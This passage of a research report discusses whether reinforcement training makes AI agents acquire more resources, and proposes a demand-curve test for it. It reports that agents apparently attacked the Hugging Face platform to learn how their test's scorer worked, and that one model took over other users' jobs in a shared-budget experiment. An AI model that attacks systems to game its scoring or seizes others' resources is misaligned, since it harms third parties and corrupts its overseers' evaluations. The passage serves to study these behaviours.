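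### Reinforcement training and rising capability

Developers train newer reasoning models with more reinforcement learning than they used for the models in BioBlue. Pihlakas and Kuriakose leave open whether this makes runaway behaviour more common, but they suspect it might, because reinforcement learning normally treats more reward as better and because a model that reasons at length may repeat the same task to itself many times. Pihlakas and colleagues also cite an experiment in which reinforcement training made language models explore more in simple choice games. Exploring means trying options other than the one that has given the most reward so far, so this result does not show that the models wanted more reward or more resources.

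Reinforcement training could also lead agents to pursue a good score instead of the task. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face seemed to do so mainly to learn how their test's scorer worked.

The experiments with several models give only limited evidence about whether more capable models acquire more on the same task. Opus 5 did better than Sonnet 5 on the shared budget but took over fewer of other users' jobs. GPT-4.1, a newer model than GPT-4o, gathered nearly 3,000 units of energy in 200 steps when it foraged alone, but never attacked its starving neighbour. These results count against a simple rule that more capable models are more aggressive, but they do not measure how much each model would take if taking more were easy and harmed no one.

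A better test would give several generations of models the same neutral instructions and, from one trial to the next, reduce what a model must give up for each unit of a resource. Each trial would be a new conversation, so that a model could not copy its earlier answers. Researchers could then draw a demand curve for each model, as they do for rats, and see whether the amount it takes levels off when it has to give up little for each unit.
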